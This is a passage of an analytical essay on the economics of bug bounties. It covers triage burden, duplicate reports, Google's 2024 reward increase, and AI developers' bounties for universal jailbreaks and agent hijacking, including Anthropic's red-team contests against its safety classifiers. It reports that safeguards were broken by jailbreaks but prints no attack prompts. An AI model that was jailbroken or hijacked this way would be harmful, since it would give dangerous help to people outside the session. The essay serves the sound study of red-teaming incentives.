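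In the main example, ten attackers are looking for a severe flaw that has a 50% chance of existing, and an attack would cost the developer 30 units. The developer offers a fixed bounty of about 20 units. If the cost of taking part rises by 36% and the bounty stays the same, the number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining researcher works harder because there is less competition, but their combined effort falls by 60% and expected damage from attacks rises by 41%. The developer saves on bounties and triage.

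| Triage burden | Developer's cost before | Developer's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

The stricter rules help the developer only if its triage burden exceeds about 0.211. This figure combines the cost of checking a report with the number of reports per unit of effort, so nobody can convert it into dollars per report. The threshold rises with the cost of an attack to the developer, from 0.118 when an attack costs 10 units to 0.849 when it costs 100. Developers with the most to lose from attacks are therefore the most likely to be worse off under the stricter rules.

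The result changes if the developer adjusts its bounty after the rules change. In the main example, the developer then never gains from the stricter rules. If it wants fewer researchers, it can save money by lowering the bounty, whereas the rules make any given number more expensive to attract. With a triage burden of 0.20, the stricter rules lead it to raise its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, but it still keeps only 42% of its researchers, and its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Once the burden reaches about 0.30, it effectively closes the programme with or without the stricter rules.

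However, the developer can't reduce the number of participants by paying less if people would take part even without a reward. Curl may be in this position, since reports kept increasing after it stopped paying.

The model's main weakness is that it contains no invalid reports, although platforms introduced these rules to stop them. It compares the loss of good researchers only with the saving from checking less of their work, and leaves out the benefit of deterring spam. The threshold also depends on how much attackers can gain, and falls to between 0.03 and 0.20 when lower gains give them 5% to 50% of first finds. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers does less harm.

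Oyama and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require knowing the triage burden. A rule has helped if the money it saved on triage and bounties exceeds the cost of an attack times the drop in the number of valid severe reports. For example, if an attack costs $100,000, a rule that saved $250,000 and lost two such reports would pass. If it lost three, the test would be inconclusive, because attackers might not have found all three flaws.

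Developers should count the total number of valid reports, because the success rate per researcher can be misleading. In the main example, each remaining researcher's chance of being first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so a platform that tracked only this figure would think the rules were working.

### Cheaper search means more duplicates

Even if every report were valid, better tools would make a large prize more wasteful. If AI raises each researcher's chance of finding the $100,000 flaw in the earlier example from 50% to 90%, a second search adds only 0.9 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $9,000, because the first will probably succeed. But if both researchers compete for a winner-takes-all prize of $100,000, there is a 99% chance that one of them wins it, so each expects to earn half of $99,000, or $49,500. The second researcher therefore expects to earn $40,500 more than their search adds, up from $12,500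 when each had a 50% chance.

If AI also cuts the cost of a search to $1,000, the efficient number of searchers is two, for a net gain of $97,000. A third would add only $900 of benefit, less than the cost of the search. But with a $100,000 prize and an unlimited supply of researchers, 99 would search, at a cost of $99,000 of the benefit. About 89 of them would find the flaw, and checking their reports at $200 each would cost another $17,800, leaving society worse off than if nobody had searched.

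A prize of between about $2,000 and $3,000 would attract exactly two searchers. This is one reason for a developer to cut rewards for flaws that AI tools find easily, as Google did for Chrome. Such a small prize need not lead finders to sell a $100,000 flaw instead of reporting it, because a buyer with the same tools could find the flaw for about $1,100 on average and would have little reason to pay much more. Attackers could find it just as cheaply, so repairing it quickly matters more than offering a large reward.

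These figures assume that researchers succeed or fail independently, which is less likely when they use the same AI models. If two researchers' tools always found the same flaws, the second search would add nothing, yet the prize would still offer each researcher $45,000. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's reports, as one would expect if many researchers used similar tools. A developer could get more for its money by rewarding researchers who search in different ways.

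### When the developer searches too

The developer can use the same tools, which reduces what outsiders add. If the developer's scan has a 90% chance of finding the flaw and runs at the same time as Ana's search, her search adds only 0.5 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $5,000 and is no longer worth its $30,000 cost. It could become worthwhile again if the developer scanned first and found nothing, unless that failure meant the flaw was too hard for her as well. A developer with a good scan should therefore run it before opening a bounty, so that researchers can concentrate on what it misses.

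Google has moved in this direction. Its Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. After a surge in outside reports in early 2026, Google also redirected its rewards towards flaws that add to those it finds itself.

When a developer repeatedly scans its own system, the value of an outside report depends on how much sooner it gets a flaw fixed. Suppose a flaw does $1,000 of expected harm a day. A report that leads to an immediate repair is worth $100,000 if the flaw would otherwise have stayed open for 100 days, but only $10,000 if the developer's scan would have led to the same repair ten days later.

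To set a VCG payment, the developer must know what would have happened without the report. It can only guess what human researchers would have found, but it can rerun an automated scan. It could save a copy of the scan when Ana's report arrives and run it ten times on the version she tested. If three runs find the flaw, her report added about 70% of the repair's value, assuming the developer would have scanned only once. The developer would pay less if it secretly used a better scan or pointed the scan at the right place, so an independent judge would need to hold the copy and run the test.

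## What existing programmes show about payment

None of the AI bounties described below uses a VCG-style payment, which would pay researchers what their reports add. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announce their rewards in advance and judge for themselves whether a report qualifies. Their experience therefore can't show whether VCG-style payments would lead to efficient search, but it can show how hard some flaws are to find and whether higher rewards attract more searching, an assumption behind every rule in the earlier sections. The most detailed evidence on rewards is about conventional security bugs at Google.

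### Google's 2024 reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty. The maximum for its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for its lowest-priority products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues studied more than 900 bugs that 487 researchers reported to the programmes with higher rewards. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google programmes that the increase did not cover.

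After the increase, Google received 48.33 bugs a month, about 37% more than the 35.38 before it. The comparison programmes went from 14.88 to 16.5, a change small enough to be chance. Because a trend that had already begun could also explain Google's rise, Wang and colleagues tested whether the numbers jumped at the date of the change. They found no significant jump for bugs as a whole, but stronger evidence of one for some of the most valuable bugs.

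| Kind of bug | Change per month | Estimated jump in July 2024 | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +12.94 | 10.08 (p = 0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +5.45 | 6.33 (p = 0.42) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +3.17 | 3.95 (p = 0.07) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | +3.00 | 2.34 (p = 0.03) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Severity measures how bad an attack would be, and the tier depends on which product it hits. Google's reviewers label exceptionally good reports "high merit". The p-value is the chance of seeing a jump at least this large if the true jump were zero. The elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid for them.

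The Tier 0 elasticity is so high partly because Google had received so few of these bugs before the reward increased. The figures imply about one every three months before the increase and ten every three months after. One or two more early bugs would have changed the elasticity considerably, which is why the interval is so wide. Even at the bottom of that interval, the number of Tier 0 bugs rose by a larger percentage than the reward.

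Some of the effort probably came from less valuable work. Bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, and from roughly ten a month to seven. Google had also raised the maximum reward for Tier 2, from $31,337 to $75,000, but by less than for Tier 0. This fits the earlier argument that researchers compare rewards when deciding where to search.

Each additional bug cost Google about $11,500 in extra spending, almost three times the new average reward. Its average payment per bug rose from $1,507 to $4,175, and its monthly spending rose from about $53,300 to $201,800. About $94,400 of that increase came from paying more for the 35 bugs a month that Google was already receiving. This split is rough because the average also rose as researchers turned to more valuable bugs. Having to pay more for bugs it would receive anyway is why a developer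 that counts payments as a cost sets its prize below the efficient level. The number of high-merit reports responded more strongly, and the extra spending was about $16,800 for each additional one, not far above their average reward of $13,000.

### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before the payment increase, from newcomers. Veterans found many of the additional Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, which suggests that they shifted their effort to the better-paid work. Newcomers also reported more high-value bugs than earlier newcomers had.

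The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but they now included a small group who each found many bugs in their first six months. Few of this group had moved from Google's other programmes, but they may have moved from other companies' programmes, which the data do not cover. If they did, society gained less than Google did, because the other companies lost those researchers' work.

The paper explains the pattern by distinguishing professional researchers from incidental ones. Most participants are incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product or search as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward does not lead them to find more bugs. Professionals earn much of their income from bugs, so a higher reward can persuade them to take on a harder search or switch to a different company. If this is right, many people have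 search costs close to zero, a few have high costs, and there may be hardly anyone in between. The earlier examples miss this important feature of the market because they spread search costs evenly over a range.

### How much of the change the rewards caused

Google made other changes in the same period. In October 2024 it moved its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the main programme's bugs, into a separate programme with similar rewards and its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out all cloud bugs, the total number of bugs no longer rose after July, but the numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did. The evidence for a rise in valuable bugs is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 37% rise overall.

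Other influences could have hidden part of the effect of the higher rewards. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting. The study excluded bugs from grants and special events, so it did not count their work for the grant. A difficult bug can also take months to find, and some researchers would have learned of the higher rewards late, so a test for a sudden jump in July could easily miss a response that built up over the autumn.

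The number of bugs to find also changes as a company releases new software. The study could not measure this, though it reports no known major changes to the products covered during 2024. The main analysis covers only six months because AI tools and higher rewards at other companies affected the market in 2025.

The increase may not have been permanent. Total bugs continued to rise in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. If so, the elasticity for the first six months partly measures how quickly researchers worked through a backlog, and a developer would be wrong to expect the same number of valuable bugs every year.

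### A weaker response across many companies

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated a much weaker response to money, using more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. At the median, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the bounty would bring only 10–20% more valid reports. They concluded that researchers search largely for reasons other than money and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from offering a bounty.

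Comparing bounties with the number of reports can mislead, because a company may raise its bounty when it is receiving fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng tried to correct for this with statistical methods that used outside events, such as major data breaches, and earlier values of their variables. But they had no measure of how serious the bugs were or how much software each programme covered, and their model explained only 40% of the variation in reports.

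The HackerOne and Google estimates conflict less than they seem to. Google's elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, barely above the HackerOne range. The large elasticities apply only to rare, valuable bugs, which have little effect on the overall figure when every valid report counts equally. If 95% of a programme's reports have an elasticity of 0.1 and the other 5% have an elasticity of 2, the overall elasticity is about 0.2.

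The size of the increase may matter too. Sridhar and Ng give the median HackerOne bounty as $800, so a 10% rise would add $80, which is unlikely to persuade a professional to spend weeks learning how a company's systems work. Google, by contrast, more than tripled its top reward. Suppose 90 people stumble on bugs and would each report one for $200, while ten professionals would each find one if they searched, but would search only for a reward of at least $5,000. Raising the reward from $500 to $4,000 would bring in no more bugs, but raising it to $5,000 would bring in ten more. An average over many small changes could miss this effect.

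A third difference is that Google is a famous company with valuable targets, while the HackerOne estimate describes a typical programme. Google may have attracted professionals from elsewhere, which a small company could not do by offering a slightly higher bounty. Sridhar and Ng found no sign that new programmes reduced the number of reports that existing ones received. But they counted mostly ordinary reports, and companies are more likely to compete for the few people who find the best bugs. According to figures that Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of HackerOne's researchers submitted nearly 40% of its valid reports.

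### What the elasticity means for a developer's offer

The elasticity affects how far below a flaw's value a developer will set its reward. Suppose each flaw is worth V to the developer and no two researchers ever find the same one. If the elasticity e stays constant, the reward that maximises the developer's profit is

V × e / (1 + e).

With an elasticity of 0.2, the developer would offer about $16,700 for a $100,000 flaw. With Google's estimate of 1.34 for high-merit reports, it would offer about $57,300. The efficient reward is the full $100,000 in both cases, because without duplicates each find adds its full value. A developer therefore gains by paying little when researchers respond weakly to money, but the low payment is still inefficient.

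Underpaying does more harm when researchers respond strongly to the reward. If they respond weakly, most would search anyway, so offering $16,700 instead of $100,000 would bring in only 30% fewer flaws. An offer of $57,300 to researchers who respond strongly would bring in 53% fewer than $100,000 would, despite being much more generous.

These figures are too uncertain to use for setting a price. The interval around the 1.34 estimate runs from 0.36 to 5.39, which would put the developer's best offer anywhere between $26,500 and $84,400. The formula also ignores duplicates, which lower the efficient prize.

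### How AI developers pay for model flaws

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic sets the amount using an internal scoring guide and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those Anthropic accepts can test a copy of its latest model for free, which removes one cost of searching.

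OpenAI's biology programme works in much the same way. Its separate safety programme is open to the public and mainly covers AI agents, including cases where an attacker hijacks a user's agent or an OpenAI agent takes a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The safety programme excludes jailbreaks. Google pays at most $20,000, for the most serious kind of AI flaw in one of its most important products, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google's rewards depend on both the flaw and the product, and exclude jailbreaks and invented facts.

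| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | If someone else reported the flaw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | No reward unless the jailbreak is new |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | The April 2026 round reserved the full reward for the first finder |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | The public | Same rules as its security programme, which credits the first finder |
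| Google, AI products | $20,000 | The public | Google's main programme closes the report as a duplicate |

All four therefore come close to a winner-takes-all prize, though Anthropic and OpenAI can also pay smaller amounts for partial success. In a 2024 version of its security rules, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in its code or configuration. Like the VCG payment, this credit depended on a repair, but the VCG payment also takes into account whether someone else would have reported the flaw anyway.

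Google's main programme also closes reports of issues that its own staff found first. A VCG payment would be zero in that case too.

Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, when it tested an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). If better safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find, developers have to offer more to keep the same people searching. In the running example, a researcher searching alone breaks even at a prize of $60,000, but would need $120,000 if the chance of success fell from 50% to 25%.

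### Small payments in OpenAI's safety programme

The maximum reward can be a poor guide to what researchers earn. A few days after OpenAI launched its safety programme in March 2026, the news site DIGIT reported that the programme had rewarded two reports, at an average of $500. OpenAI's longer-running security programme had rewarded 417, with a recent average of $590.95. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six rewarded safety reports and an average payment of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. The paper also gives the programme's start as July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so a monthly rate calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

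At $250 a report, a researcher who has an even chance of success and values their time at $50 an hour can justify searching for two and a half hours. With the same odds and hourly value, someone expecting the $7,500 maximum could justify 75 hours. Researchers who learn about the average payment will tend to try quick attacks and skip harder ones.

The post suggests that there may be few rewards because OpenAI's products are already fairly secure, which it considers most likely, because few people know about the programme, or because the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money. The number of rewards can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. Six finds from two thousand searchers would be stronger evidence that the products are secure than six finds from twenty.

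### What Anthropic's jailbreak hunters found

Anthropic has published more useful figures from a test of classifiers, which are filters that look for dangerous content in users' questions and the model's answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants in the first private round had to find a single technique that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

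In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated system to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days after the start, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two counted as a single participant, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

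The rules promised $30,000 in total, but Anthropic paid $55,000 because it decided afterwards to reward the other two successful participants. The extra $25,000 could not have attracted anyone to this contest, but it may lead people to expect a reward for coming second in future contests, which would bring those contests closer to paying for duplicates. Whether the later finds added anything depends on whether Anthropic could have closed all four routes with the same repair.

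Most participants earned nothing. The promised prizes came to about $8 per hour of participants' time, and the actual payments to about $15. At $50 an hour for skilled work, that time was worth $185,000, more than three times what Anthropic paid. Some participants must have placed a low value on their time, enjoyed the challenge, wanted recognition or overestimated their chances. The prizes also can't explain why people joined in the first two days.

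A later round tested a newer version of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts revealed one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak.

The rounds without a universal jailbreak are weak evidence of strong safeguards, because they involved too little testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public contest, 3,000 hours of testing would find none 44% of the time, and 1,700 hours would find none 63% of the time. The rate is itself very uncertain, because a single find in 3,700 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 660 hours to one in 146,000. Anthropic has better evidence for the newer safeguards from a test in which replacing the old classifiers with one that reads questions and answers together cut human testers'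 successful attempts by more than half.

The rate also probably wasn't constant. All four successes came at the end of the week, so participants may have needed several days to work out how the system behaved. In that case, 100 people working 10 hours each are less likely to succeed than 10 people working 100 hours each.

Differences in skill may explain how a bounty can work even when it doesn't cover the average cost of a find. At $50 an hour, $35,000 pays for 700 hours, far fewer than the 3,700 in the contest. But the top 7% of HackerOne's researchers submitted almost six times as many valid reports as the average. A jailbreak hunter who was six times as productive per hour as the average contestant would need about 620 hours and make a small profit. The comparison is rough because the best researchers may submit more reports partly by working longer hours.

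Anthropic also measured errors in its automatic grader, which decided whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Correcting the errors would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected participants ran the grader again. Researchers can't do that when they have to wait weeks for a company's staff to read a report. The grader also made the search easier than a real attack, because participants learned immediately whether they had succeeded.

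### Which flaws companies will pay for

The programmes of the three large developers are not typical. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 40% offered money for reports of flaws, 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, 8% provided only a contact address, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Among companies that develop their own models, only 8% had no public way to report one.

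A researcher who wants no money may still not report a flaw if the company has no disclosure policy. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly a quarter said they had held back a vulnerability because the company had no such policy and they feared legal trouble.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that resembled conventional security bugs than reports of failures in model behaviour.

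| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense if the worst result is a rude answer, but not if a user wants help with a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned unsafe content, which companies often exclude.

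An exclusion is in effect a reward of zero. Google's results suggest that this will discourage professionals who look for flaws more than people who find one by chance. It may also shift researchers' effort towards the flaws the company does pay for, just as the higher rewards for Tier 0 seem to have drawn researchers away from Tier 2.

Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI flaws than for the most serious conventional ones. Some programmes may pay less for AI flaws because they do less harm or are easier to find.

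These policies change quickly. Companies made 205 changes to the parts about AI between 2018 and August 2025, and OpenAI has since started paying the public for reports of agent hijacking. The table therefore describes what companies would accept in 2025.

### Which quantities anyone has measured

Nobody in these programmes has measured what a repair is worth. Google's tiers and severity grades rank flaws but don't measure, in dollars, how much harm a repair prevents. The reward shows only what the company was willing to pay. Exploit brokers' prices, which Wang and colleagues describe as often orders of magnitude higher than bounties, show what buyers would pay to use a flaw, and that amount can be much more or less than the harm the flaw would do. Without knowing what a repair is worth, nobody can tell whether Google's $101,010 is above or below the efficient prize.

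Calculating the VCG payment also requires knowing the value the developer would have obtained without the report. Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the bugs outsiders find for Google differ from those its own staff and tools would have found. A company could start to answer this question by delaying some of its internal scans until after a bounty round, then checking how many of the outsiders' bugs those scans find.

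Anthropic's estimates of hours come closest to measuring search cost. They give an average of 16 hours or more per person in the private round and 11 hours in the public contest, but not what an hour cost each person. Google's elasticities also bear on costs, since they show roughly how many more bugs researchers report when the reward rises, but they don't show what any individual spent.

Anthropic's contest gives a measure of the chance of discovery because it recorded both how many people tried and how many succeeded. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight questions and one found a clear universal jailbreak. Google's data include only people who sent a report, so they don't show how many searched without success.

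Duplicate reports could help to fill this gap, but Wang and colleagues' data include each bug only once. Suppose Ana finds 40 flaws in a system, Ben independently finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Ana has found 12 of Ben's 30, so her chance of finding any given flaw is about 40%. If her 40 flaws are 40% of the total, the system has about 100 flaws, and together they have found 58. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method would probably underestimate the total here, because easy flaws are more likely to appear on both lists. Most of the flaws left out of the estimate would be hard to find.
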